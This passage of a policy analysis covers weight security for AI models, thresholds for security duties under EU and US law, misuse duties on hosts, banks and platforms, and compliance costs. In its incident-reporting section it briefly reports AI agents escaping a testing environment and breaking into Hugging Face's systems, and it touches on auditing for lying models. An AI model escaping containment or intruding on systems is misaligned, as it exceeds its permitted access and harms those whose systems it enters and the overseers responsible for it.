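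The attackers most relevant to ordinary crime are in the first three rows, though a state that stole a model could also publish it. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks would count mainly as insider problems, and RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant risk. When a developer gives copies of a model to customers or researchers, the model is only as secure as the least careful recipient keeps it.

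RAND wrote the scale for frontier models, which it assumed take up terabytes of storage. Moving that much data takes time, and an alert developer may notice. A compressed model of 40 billion parameters takes up about 20 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Mid-sized models are therefore easier to steal than the models the scale was written for, and a developer that relies on spotting large transfers could miss the theft. RAND also excludes models whose weights aren't critical to secure, and says there is no value in protecting particular copies of a model that is already public.

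Leading developers rarely say which RAND security level they meet. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker gave a personal estimate because the information was "not publicly stated anywhere". Developers' published frameworks give some clues. Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 standard in May 2025 and said that it guards against most criminal groups but not the most sophisticated state attackers, which roughly corresponds to SL3. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommends RAND levels for models with certain dangerous abilities, but this doesn't show how well its models are protected. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists security controls without using RAND's scale.

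These statements don't show what level of security any of the three companies has at the end of 2026. A company can also protect its newest model and its smaller models at different levels. A regulator that wants to know how well a mid-sized model is protected would have to ask about that model and have someone test the answer.

### Counting only what the leak added

A leak adds only the crimes that criminals couldn't have committed without the leaked model, so counting every crime that involved the model can overstate the harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that police link 1,200 frauds to a gang using a leaked model in the year after the leak, 100 in each month. An equally good open-weight model appears three months after the leak. The gang could have used the free model for the last 900 frauds, so the leak didn't cause them, even if the gang never switched. Suppose also that the gang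 could have carried out 240 of the first 300 with an older free model. The leak then added 60 frauds, or 5 percent of the total.

The same reasoning gives a forecast for a model that hasn't leaked:

crimes added by a leak = crimes per month with the leaked model × head start in months × share that would fail without it

In the example, that is 100 × 3 × 0.2, or 60. Any effect of missing safeguards, special training data or personal data has to be added separately, because it can continue after the head start ends. The share that would fail is the hardest number to estimate, and it depends heavily on the type of crime.

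Measuring the harm against a world without AI, as Anthropic's September report does, would also overstate what a leak added. Blaming the 2023 leak for every crime involving a "Llama" model would be a cruder version of the same mistake, because it would mostly count the effects of Meta's own releases. For example, the Llama 3.1 8B Uncensored model that scored highest in AISI's fraud test is derived from weights that Meta published deliberately in 2024.

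However, the leak may have influenced those releases. Meta published Llama 2 for almost anyone to download four and a half months after the first version leaked, and some observers think the leak encouraged it to do so. If they are right, the leak indirectly added more to what criminals can use than the formula estimates. But Meta had already published other language models in 2022, so it might well have released Llama 2 openly anyway.

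## Choosing where security duties begin

Regulators cannot estimate how much crime the theft of each model on the market would add, so laws need a simpler way to decide which models carry security duties. They can use the amount of computing used in training, the model's test results, the developer's size, or whether the public can already download a better model.

According to the copy of California's frontier AI law, SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a state agency must review the law's definitions every year and consider three things: whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the decision is, and whether outsiders can check it. These criteria favor thresholds that are easy to apply, but a threshold also has to pick out models that would add to crime, and the easily applied ones turn out to do that badly.

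### Training compute

The EU draws its compute lines at 10^23 and 10^25 training operations, and California, New York and Illinois draw theirs at 10^26.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for every token, or word fragment, of training text. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. Training on that much text takes 10^23 operations for a model with about 1 billion parameters, 10^25 for one with about 110 billion, and 10^26 for one with about 1.1 trillion. These sizes are rough guides, because many large models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and further training by trial and error adds operations.

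The largest model that fits on a top gaming graphics card has about 40 billion parameters. By the same rule, training it would take about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, roughly a third of the EU's upper threshold. A model that a criminal can run at home will therefore usually fall below that threshold.

Compute thresholds are easy to apply. Developers have to reserve computing capacity long before a large training run, so they know early whether they will cross one. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that providers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the upper threshold or expecting to meet it. Outsiders have more trouble checking, because developers often keep their compute totals secret.

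Compute is a poor guide to a model's ability, and a fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate over time. At Epoch AI's estimated rate of progress, an ability that took 10^25 operations two years ago now takes about 3 × 10^23. GPT-4 is above the EU's upper threshold, while Kimi K2.5, which scores far higher on Epoch's index, is below it, so a rule based on compute alone would impose heavier duties on the weaker model.

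### Tested capability

Regulators can instead apply the duty to models that score above a certain level on tasks resembling a crime. The EU's AI Act does this in principle. Its upper tier is for models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the most advanced models. Using more than 10^25 operations in training only creates a presumption that a model has such capabilities. According to Technology's Legal Edge, a provider can contest the presumption with evidence about what its model can do. The Commission can also place a model in the tier.

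Testing is expensive mainly because of the staff time it needs. AISI's long simulated attack cost about $85 a run with one of Anthropic's best models, so a regulator could easily afford a hundred runs. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (reproduced on an unofficial website by Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*) suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations and names four risks that every provider in the upper tier must consider. If two people spent 20 days on each risk, testing one model would take 160 days of staff time. The Commission's evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If each of them works 220 days a year and does nothing else, the unit could test about 50 models a year.

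The result also depends on how hard the testers try. A model that refuses can look incapable, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when it scored lowest in AISI's fraud test. The code therefore has evaluators test the version with the fewest safeguards and put in at least as much effort as a likely criminal would. Even so, a model tested alone can do worse than it does with a person guiding it, as in the penetration testing trial by Yu and colleagues.

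Developers can't know a model's score before training it, and one score won't cover every crime. A test of browser attacks doesn't measure whether a model will carry on a romance scam or make fake nude photographs. Regulators would need a separate test and threshold for each crime they care about.

### The developer's size

California, New York and Illinois reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The total covers the previous calendar year and includes revenue from companies under common control, so a large company can't avoid the duties by training its model in a small subsidiary. Accountants already calculate this figure, so the threshold costs almost nothing to apply.

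A revenue threshold for security duties is mainly a judgement about who can afford security. Stopping a criminal syndicate takes specialised staff and equipment, which a company with twenty employees may not be able to pay for. But revenue is a poor guide to what a stolen model could do. A start-up can train a strong model a year before its income catches up, and its security is probably weaker than a large company's, which makes it an easier target. People who modify open-weight models to stop them refusing requests often earn no revenue from them.

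### What the public can download

The fourth approach compares the model with the best one that anyone can download. Of the four, it comes closest to measuring marginal uplift. It also accounts for the model's head start over open models, since the security duties end once an open model overtakes the model.

To apply this line, someone has to run both models on the same tests and repeat the comparison as new open models appear. Small choices in the method affect how long a model stays covered. For example, a regulator who used Epoch AI's stricter test of when an open model has caught up would extend every model's coverage by about two months.

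### The law in December 2026

| Law | Compute line | Revenue line | Duty to protect weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, lower tier | 10^23 | None | None |
| EU AI Act, upper tier | 10^25 (presumption) | None | Adequate protection against theft, with an exemption in the code of practice |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | $500 million | Publish a security plan and follow it |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 10^26 | $500 million | The same |
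| Illinois SB 315, plan from 1 January 2028 | 10^26 | $500 million | The same, with a yearly outside audit |

The EU's lower threshold determines which models count as general-purpose AI. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set it at 10^23 operations for models that can generate language, or images or video from text. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch AI had found at least 201 models above that figure and another 126 that might be. Models that do only one narrow job, such as transcribing speech, do not count as general-purpose. Providers in this lower tier must document their models, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data, but they have no security duty under the Act's general-purpose rules.

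Providers in the upper tier must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks and protect the model and the buildings and machines that hold it. They can show that they comply by following the voluntary code of practice or in another way (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

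The EU's Digital Omnibus amended the AI Act in 2026, banning nudification apps and delaying the rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028. The rules for general-purpose AI went ahead on schedule, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The Commission can change the compute threshold without a new law, because Article 51 tells it to update the figure when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary (ai-act-law.eu). A review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). As of April, however, the Commission had not committed to a change, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

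The three American laws are nearly identical. A developer above both limits must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that covers, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights from theft by outsiders or staff. None of the laws sets a minimum level of security, so a developer can comply by carrying out a modest plan. The text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including when a developer breaks its own framework. Illinois adds the strongest check, an audit. Under the bill text in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary of the findings.

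Developers above the compute line but below the revenue line have lighter duties. They must publish basic information about each new model and report serious incidents, but they don't need a plan for protecting weights.

These state laws barely address ordinary crime. They focus on "catastrophic risk", meaning the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. By comparison, all the AI-related losses Americans reported to the FBI in 2025 totaled $893 million. A theft of model weights is reportable only if it leads to death, bodily injury or a catastrophe, so a developer whose stolen model was used to run thousands of romance scams might not have to report the theft under these laws.

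Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models are above the American line today, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

Congress may override all three laws. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would block state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The wording could cover the three frontier laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft would impose federal requirements on frontier developers instead. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House also wants to stop states from regulating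 how companies develop AI, but would let them keep enforcing general laws against fraud. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal attempt so far, but said Congress should not pass it without narrowing the override and strengthening federal powers. The draft has not become law, so the state rules stand.

### The exemption in the EU code

In the code's sixth commitment, signatories promise to protect their models from theft by outside criminals and insiders. The code describes the criminals as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million, which is close to the third of RAND's five levels. The commitment exempts any model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model the public can download.

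The exemption reflects marginal risk, because a thief gains almost nothing by stealing a model weaker than one available for free. It also releases old models such as GPT-4 from security duties, while a compute threshold would continue to cover them.

#### One careless release

The most serious objection is that one company could immediately and permanently exempt every weaker closed model by recklessly publishing a very strong one. The wording sets no condition on who publishes the weights, so weights that a thief posted online would seem to count too. One company's security failure could then release its competitors from their duty to prevent similar thefts.

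Defenders of the exemption can answer that the careless release did the damage, and that locking up weaker models afterwards wouldn't undo it. They are right about protection against theft, but the decision to publish is a better target for rules. The code addresses that decision by requiring signatories to judge a model's risks acceptable before they release it, and it suggests holding back the weights at first as one precaution. But a developer that ignores those rules can still publish, and a fine afterwards doesn't make the weights private again.

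Good security takes a long time to build, so a company that expects its duty to lapse in six months may not invest in it. This problem is limited, because a company that keeps releasing near-frontier models always has at least one that the duty covers. Only a developer that is always behind the open models avoids the duty entirely, and a thief who wants a generally capable model has little reason to steal from it.

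The state laws take the opposite approach to the same problem. They exclude information from "catastrophic risk" if people can already get it in similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the laws' term for a general-purpose model. A developer in California can therefore point to a library or a search engine, but can't argue that a rival's model would have given the same answer. This works like a fixed baseline, so a long series of releases can't gradually weaken the duty. However, developers may have to guard against giving out information that any downloaded model would supply. The exclusion covers only information, so it doesn't help a developer whose model carries out attacks itself.

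#### What "inferior" means

The commitment doesn't specify a test, a list of abilities or a margin of error. A closed model could be worse than the best open one at science questions but better at long hacking tasks, and it isn't clear whether it would count as inferior.

If "inferior" means worse at everything, few models will qualify for the exemption. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers compare ten abilities and a generally weaker closed model has a 10 percent chance of being ahead on each. If the chances are independent, the model is behind on all ten only 35 percent of the time (0.9^10), so about two-thirds of such models would still have security duties. Real abilities tend to rise together, which would make that share smaller. If "inferior" means worse on average, more models will qualify, but the rule could exempt a model with one dangerous speciality, such as one trained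 on unpublished software flaws.

Under the code's glossary, comparisons for this commitment are between single versions of models. A developer therefore can't combine the coding of one open model with the languages of another, although criminals can, as the operator who stole 600,000 payment cards did. The exemption is stricter here than marginal reasoning would be, because a closed model could stay covered even if, for each task, some open model did better.

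The glossary also defines "model" as one in the upper tier. Read literally, this might exclude open models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, such as Kimi K2.5, from the comparison, however good they are. The exception would be any that the Commission placed in the tier for other reasons. The exclusion probably matters little as long as some larger open model is at least as strong.

A reasonable reply is that the code already contains a better test. Elsewhere it lets developers do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on benchmarks of general ability and of the specific risk, must not introduce materially different ways of causing harm, and must have no other known difference that makes it more dangerous. Developers must leave a wide safety margin for measurement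 error. If the earlier model turns out not to be safe, they have six months to find another model for comparison or do the full work.

The Commission could apply the same test to the word "inferior", one risk at a time. A safety margin would extend coverage by a modest and predictable period. The frontier gains about 14 points a year on Epoch's index, so if open models improve at the same pace, each point of margin would keep a closed model covered for about 26 more days. A three-point margin would add about eleven weeks, which seems justified because it would avoid arguments about ties.

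#### Theft and misuse

The exemption removes only the duty to protect weights. The code's separate commitment on safety measures, which include monitoring what users ask for and limiting who gets access, still applies to an exempt model. Another possible criticism is that the exemption overlooks criminals who pay for an account with a weaker hosted model because it's convenient, but the exemption doesn't cause this problem.

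The criticism is fairer when applied to the whole code. Its safety measures address four named systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, large-scale sophisticated cyberattacks, and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Child abuse images and non-consensual intimate images appear only as examples for developers to consider. Romance scams and scams that charge an advance fee for free furniture aren't on the list. Hosted models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations usually fall outside these commitments anyway.

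### Four models against four lines

The table applies each kind of line to cases from earlier sections. The compute column uses the current legal figures, and the last column uses the code's exemption as if it applied to all models.

| Model | Training compute | Tested capability | Developer's size | Compared with downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Uncensored, which gave the most usable answers in AISI's fraud test | About 7 × 10^23: EU lower tier only | A fraud test would cover it; a hacking test probably would not | Covers Meta, but not the people who altered the model | Not covered, already public |
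| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which carried out attacks in the theft of 600,000 cards | Uncertain; a low-cost model may be below 10^25 | Covered if the line is ordinary break-ins, but probably not if it is taking over a browser | Covered only if DeepSeek earns over $500 million | Not covered, already public |
| An open image model that people use for fake nudes | Usually the EU lower tier at most | Covered only by a test for such images | Misses hobbyists and small companies | Not covered, already public |
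| A hosted model two months behind the frontier | Probably the EU upper tier, perhaps the states' line too | Covered by most tests | Covered at the largest companies | Covered for about four months if open models lag by six |

All four approaches can cover the last model, the only one in the table whose weights are still worth stealing. Anyone can download the other three, so a duty to protect their weights would achieve nothing. For preventing theft, the comparison with downloads therefore correctly excludes them.

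Thresholds based on capability, training compute or developer revenue don't deal well with misuse. A capability threshold low enough to cover the 8-billion-parameter model would also cover a great many ordinary models, and the person who uploaded the altered version could ignore it. The service through which the card thief rented models was in a position to notice the attacks, whatever the models' training compute or their makers' revenue. It therefore makes more sense to place misuse duties on the service that gives people access, and the threshold should depend on what the service lets them do. The Grok case supports this for images, because the danger came from an editing tool placed beneath everyone's photographs.

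For preventing theft, the thresholds work best in sequence. Compute is a simple first screen that developers can use early on to see whether a model might need protection. Comparing models with the best downloadable ones can then rule out the old and weak, leaving only a few for the expensive tests. A regulator that used the EU's 10^25 figure for the screen would still miss strong models trained with less compute, so it would need the power to add a model by name, which the Commission has. Revenue would be more useful for deciding how much help or time a small developer gets than for deciding whether its model needs guarding.

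### Raising the lines or lowering them

Most political pressure is to raise the thresholds. Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the 10^25 figure, which dates from 2023, because tens of models were about to pass it. The Act's logic supports them, since the upper tier is for models that match the most advanced ones, and a fixed threshold gradually covers more models that don't. The American threshold has a milder version of the same problem, if the projection of more than 200 models by 2030 is right.

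The other argument for setting the threshold high is that it spares smaller developers the burden of compliance. California's legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, makes a similar argument against a California law on training data, which applies to developers of every size. The federal draft would concentrate reporting at the frontier and exempt start-ups, open-source developers and organisations with fewer resources. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the American policy institute CSIS, found that the most demanding state bills failed, while those that became law mirror what large developers already do.

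One argument for lower thresholds is that AI training is becoming more efficient. If the same amount of computation produces a more capable model each year, a fixed threshold will exempt increasingly dangerous models. Article 51 cites better algorithms and hardware as reasons to revise its threshold. California's legislature also found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. According to Roll Call, a safety group complained that the federal draft does too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", though that complaint was about the whole plan, not only where its duties begin.

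The efficiency argument is weaker for theft than it first looks. When an ability becomes cheap to train, open-weight developers can afford it too, so a criminal who wants it will soon have a free source. The models worth guarding are still those more capable than anything free to download, and most of these take a lot of compute to train. Some closed models are exceptions because they were trained very efficiently or on special data, but a regulator can cover them by naming or testing them, without lowering the compute threshold for everyone.

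The efficiency argument is sound for misuse, but lowering the compute threshold is a poor way to act on it. Covering the small model that did best in AISI's fraud test would mean lowering the threshold from 10^25 to below 10^24, which would also cover a great many harmless models. In the American laws, the duties would need to change, because they concern only disasters with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Lowering the threshold in those laws from 10^26 would, on its own, do little about scams, card theft or fake nudes.

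## Choosing the duties and weighing them against their cost

Once a threshold determines who has a duty, the regulator must still decide what the duty requires. The main options apply at different points between the training of a model and a victim's loss. A developer that secures its model weights does not protect a teenager whose classmate made a fake nude with a free program, while a bank that freezes a payment helps a fraud victim whichever model generated the messages.

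### Which duty reduces which harm

| Duty | Harm it reduces | Harm it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Weight security | Crimes that need the stolen model; exposure of personal data the model has memorised | Anything done with published models or through accounts |
| Account checks and abuse monitoring | Crimes committed through a hosted service | Anything done on a private machine |
| Testing before an open release | Crimes that no downloadable model yet makes possible | Crimes with models already released |
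| Incident reporting | Repeat attacks, if the warning arrives in time | The first attack, and misuse that nobody notices |
| Duties on sites that host models | Casual use of models built for abuse | Use of copies people already have |
| Duties on banks, telecoms firms and platforms | Fraud and the spread of abusive images, whatever tool the offender used | Harm that needs no payment, call or post, such as destroyed data |

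Weight security has the narrowest reach. It does nothing about models already published, which were used for most of the work in the theft of 600,000 payment cards and gave the most usable answers in AISI's fraud test. Under the EU code, developers must protect a model only until they release it publicly or retire it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Weight security also doesn't stop rivals from copying a model through its answers, or criminals from using someone else's account.

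Account checks and abuse monitoring work best together. Monitoring finds the abuse, while an identity check makes a ban harder to evade and gives police a name. They work well when a few people cause much of the harm. For example, nine accounts were behind a fifth of the sexualised Grok images that researchers found on X. They work badly when criminal requests look like honest work, as the requests from the hacker who broke into 14 companies did. Criminals can also buy or steal an account that has already passed the checks. Honest customers are worse off in some ways, because the provider scans their conversations and sometimes refuses legitimate security work.

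Testing before an open release matters because the developer can still change its plans. If testers find that a model can take over a well-protected browser, the developer can delay the release, retrain the model without the dangerous material or offer it only as a hosted service. The test has to cover a version that doesn't refuse requests, since uncensored copies appear soon after any release. The EU code tells developers to give independent evaluators free access to their most advanced versions, including ones with minimal safeguards, unless they provide equally safe models. Evaluators who act in good faith can normally publish their findings within 30 business days. But testing can't undo earlier releases, and regulators have little power over a developer that publishes abroad and accepts the risk of a fine.

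Incident reporting helps the next target more than the current one. A bank was able to recall the Oregon city government's $6 million payment because an account had been frozen after another fraud. A developer that reports a stolen key or an unusual attack could help others in the same way.

How often that happens depends on how an incident is defined. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that California's law did not require a report, because its definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. In 2023, OpenAI chose not to notify the authorities of a significant breach because it judged that the attacker was acting alone, according to *Accelerating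 AI Data Center Security* from IAPS, an AI policy think tank. The EU code has broader triggers for reporting. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

#### Sites that host models

Some sites let people download models, and some companies run open-weight models for paying customers. Companies that run these models can have the same monitoring duty as any other provider. A duty that covered only developers would have missed the services that the Russian state hackers and the card thief relied on.

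A download site can only remove a model or refuse to list it. That makes the model harder for new users to get but doesn't affect existing copies, including those on other sites. If a site removed every model labelled "uncensored", uploaders would probably drop the label, and novelists and security researchers would lose tools they use lawfully. A narrower rule against models built to depict a particular person without consent looks easier to defend, because such models have few good uses and their names and sample images often show whom they depict.

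#### Banks, telecoms firms and platforms

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) gives an economic argument for placing duties further from the model. In this RAND framework, people acquire an AI capability when its value to them exceeds the cost of getting it. As hardware and algorithms improve, the cost falls, more people want the capability, and the authorities have more people to watch. Export controls and rules on cloud access raise the cost and buy time. Sytsma recommends using that time to protect the other inputs that turn a capability into harm, because these may stay scarce after the models become common.

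The framework is theoretical and covers dangerous AI capabilities in general, but it suits fraud well. Even if a gang can download a model that writes perfect messages, it still needs phone numbers, dating-site profiles and bank accounts to receive the money.

Several countries have put duties at these points. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims of authorised fraud, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. That gives the receiving bank a reason to look for money mules among its own customers. Since December 2024, banks and telecoms firms in Singapore have had to cover certain phishing losses if they neglected set precautions, such as alerting customers to transactions or filtering scam texts. The scheme doesn't cover payments that victims knowingly made, which excludes most romance and investment scams. Australia passed a law in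 February 2025 that lets the government require banks, telecoms firms and online platforms to prevent, detect and disrupt scams. In the United States, platforms must remove fake sexual images within 48 hours of a valid request.

British losses to authorised fraud rose 19 percent in 2025, the first full year of the reimbursement rule. That is weak evidence against the rule, because nobody knows how much losses would have risen without it. Reimbursement moves the loss from the victim to the banks, and it prevents crime only if the banks then stop more payments.

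### What the duties cost

Most published cost estimates are for rules other than security duties on general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) covers the EU AI Act's high-risk systems, meaning AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring or medical devices. The DeepLearning.AI article cites a German government figure for one such system, and The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an industry appeal for lighter rules, cites the German AI Association. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* estimates the cost of rules on privacy, cybersecurity audits and risk assessments. CCIA (2024), a trade group for technology companies, quotes the US Commerce Department's estimate for a proposed rule on reporting AI training. The closest match is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis*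 (2023), which covers general-purpose models.

| Who made the estimate | Year and method | Interest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 2025; updates its original assessment of the Act | Was proposing to simplify the Act | €100–500 million a year for all high-risk systems, plus about €100 million for verification |
| Germany's Federal Statistical Office | 2024; official estimate | Government statistician | About $600,000 per high-risk system, then $100,000 a year |
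| German AI Association | 2025; study of AI standards | Represents AI companies | €300,000 a year, over €200,000 of it for certification |
| The Future Society | 2023; staff time, salaries and expert interviews | Wanted stricter rules | €0.8–1.4 million per general-purpose model |
| California Privacy Protection Agency | 2025; official impact statement | Wrote the rules | $4.8 billion over ten years for 52,326 businesses |
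| US Commerce Department | 2024; official estimate | Was proposing the rule | 5,000 hours a year across 15 companies |

The official estimates deserve as much scepticism as the industry ones. The Commission wanted to show that postponing the high-risk rules would save money, so it asked companies how much more they would spend on compliance without agreed technical standards. It reported an average increase of 34 percent, but its published percentages produce that average only if the 40 percent of respondents who gave no figure are counted as expecting no increase. Leaving them out gives about 57 percent. The Commission also acknowledged that it had no reliable evidence for estimating the cost of several of its other proposals.

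California's privacy agency estimated that its rules would bring $282 billion in benefits over ten years, nearly 60 times their cost. It put the benefits in 2037 alone at $111 billion, mostly from less cybercrime. That total is more than five times the losses that victims across the United States reported to the FBI in 2025. Unreported losses and future growth could explain part of the difference, but the cost estimate is much easier to believe than the benefit estimate.

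Some cost estimates have come to be trusted because they are often repeated. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats estimates that bringing one system into line with the AI Act costs up to €400,000, and that compliance adds up to 17 percent to development costs. Both estimates cover the Act's burden in general, so neither can be used as the cost of securing a model.

#### Paperwork and testing

The Future Society, a non-profit, based its estimate on the European Parliament's 2023 draft of the Act, which it regarded as the most demanding version under discussion. It assumed that evaluating a model trained with 10^24 operations would take five extra staff three months. Three would be legal and operations staff on €200,000 a year, and two would be researchers on about €425,000, the highest relevant salary it could find. Their pay for the three months comes to €362,500. An outside evaluation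 adds about €101,000, and documentation and quality control add €360,000. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the evaluations take longer and the total rises to about €1.4 million.

These assumptions are generous in some ways, since they use San Francisco salaries throughout. But the estimate leaves out weight security and predates both the final Act and the code of practice. The 160 days of staff time that the code's evaluations might take would cost about €310,000 at the researchers' salary.

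The computing is cheap by comparison. *Risky-Bench* (2026), a safety test for AI agents, ran about 1,000 tasks on each of seven agents and put the cost at $50 to $500 per agent. The prices and volumes it lists instead imply about $1,050 for the most expensive agent, which is still less than a day's pay for the researcher. Longer tests cost more. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), running a frontier model once through a set of software tasks costs several hundred dollars, and a harder set costs more than $2,200. Developers may repeat a test dozens of times while they adjust a model, which raises the total cost accordingly.

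These prices are harder on university groups than on developers. *The Price of Progress* cites a team that spent $5,000 testing GPT-4 on long documents, and concludes that such costs have helped move independent testing to private companies. As a result, fewer outsiders can check a developer's results.

#### Audits

Illinois is the first American state to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Future Society puts the cost of an outside evaluation at €101,000 to €410,000, depending on the model's size. This is a rough guide to the price of an audit, but an audit can involve much more than a test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines auditing as checking a developer's systems and practices against standards and verifying the developer's safety and security claims, with deep access to non-public information.

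The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in fell well short of that definition. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and answered seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. An audit on those terms would reveal little, though it would also cost the developer little.

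Goyal and colleagues also tested what auditors need by training small programs to carry out three audits, varying each program's size, how much of the model it could access and how many queries it could send. More queries and a larger program helped more than access to the model's internals when estimating whether a classifier treated two groups differently. Access to the internals was decisive for detecting when a developer had replaced the model's real answer with a false one. Access to one internal layer brought most of the gain in detecting lies told by language models.

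A regulator could therefore sometimes accept more testing instead of access that a company wants to refuse, but this would be risky if the company might have manipulated the evidence. The three experiments didn't cover weight security, which an auditor would have to check by inspecting access lists and copies of the weights, and by trying to break in.

#### Reporting

Reporting is probably the cheapest duty. The Commission assumed that reporting one cybersecurity incident takes 12 hours, or about €440 of staff time. Small firms it consulted put the full cost at €500 to €35,000, depending on the incident and the company. Businesses at a separate meeting complained about the expense but could not give a figure.

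The American proposal would have required more, with developers reporting every quarter on their training plans, safety tests and protection of their weights (Federal Register, 2024). The Commerce Department's 5,000 hours come to about 333 per company, or two months of one person's work. Even at the €425,000 salary, that is about €74,000 a year. CCIA still objected that quarterly reports were too frequent and asked for one or two a year. The rule never took effect, and President Trump revoked the order behind it in January 2025.

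Low cost doesn't ensure compliance. Extrapolating from a survey by the security company Cloudflare, the Commission estimated that the organisations covered by EU cybersecurity law have about 188,800 incidents a year. The EU's reporting system received 1,340 reports in 2024. Many incidents are too minor to report, and Cloudflare gains from making attacks look common, but even a tenth of the estimate would be 14 times the number of reports.

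#### Security

The estimates in the table leave out the cost of protecting weights, and there are few public figures for it except at the top of RAND's scale. The American think tank IFP published a proposal for government-owned data centres that could resist the most capable states, and estimated that building them would cost "tens of billions". Its authors helped to create RAND's scale and were arguing for a national programme, but that estimate is plausible for entire data centres with specially designed hardware.

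RAND's third security level, which is meant to stop criminal gangs, costs far less because it depends more on skilled staff than on new buildings. Based on The Future Society's salary figures, ten security specialists would cost between €2 million and €4.25 million a year. This is only a rough guide, because it leaves out equipment and a small developer might need fewer people.

The cost of a duty also depends on when it is announced. IAPS argues that building security into a data centre from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and that some measures are only possible then. A duty announced two years ahead would therefore cost less than the same duty announced after construction.

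Duties also cost the state money. The official analysis of SB 53 for the California Legislature describes the cost of enforcing the law's whistleblower protections as "unknown but potentially significant". IFP has estimated that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, needs at least $84 million a year for the work the White House has assigned it. Some of that spending could replace private costs, because a government laboratory that tests a small developer's model for free saves the developer from hiring its own evaluators.

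### Why small developers pay more

Much of the cost of compliance barely changes with the size of the business. A lawyer working for a start-up takes about as long to read the code of practice as one working for Google. In The Future Society's figures, a developer's total investment rises 33-fold between models of 10^24 and 10^26 operations, while the cost of compliance rises only 1.7-fold, so compliance falls from 1.34 percent of the investment to 0.07 percent.

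The share could be higher than 1.34 percent for a real start-up. The Future Society assumed that every developer spends about €41 million a year on staff, half of OpenAI's staff costs for 2022. If a start-up spent only €5 million in total on a model, the same compliance work would cost about 16 percent of that. For a large developer such as Anthropic, whose total expenses for 2025 were about $9.7 billion according to Epoch AI, €1.4 million would be less than 0.02 percent.

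California's privacy rules show the same pattern. The agency expects a small business to pay $16,377 a year and a typical one $20,431, so the small firm pays 80 percent as much from what is presumably a much smaller income. Germany's AI Association, KIBV (2026), argued that companies that have just outgrown the EU's definition of a small business face the same difficulties with compliance and raising capital as small businesses do. The Commission agreed that they needed relief, but calculated that simpler documentation would save them only about €2,000 per system.

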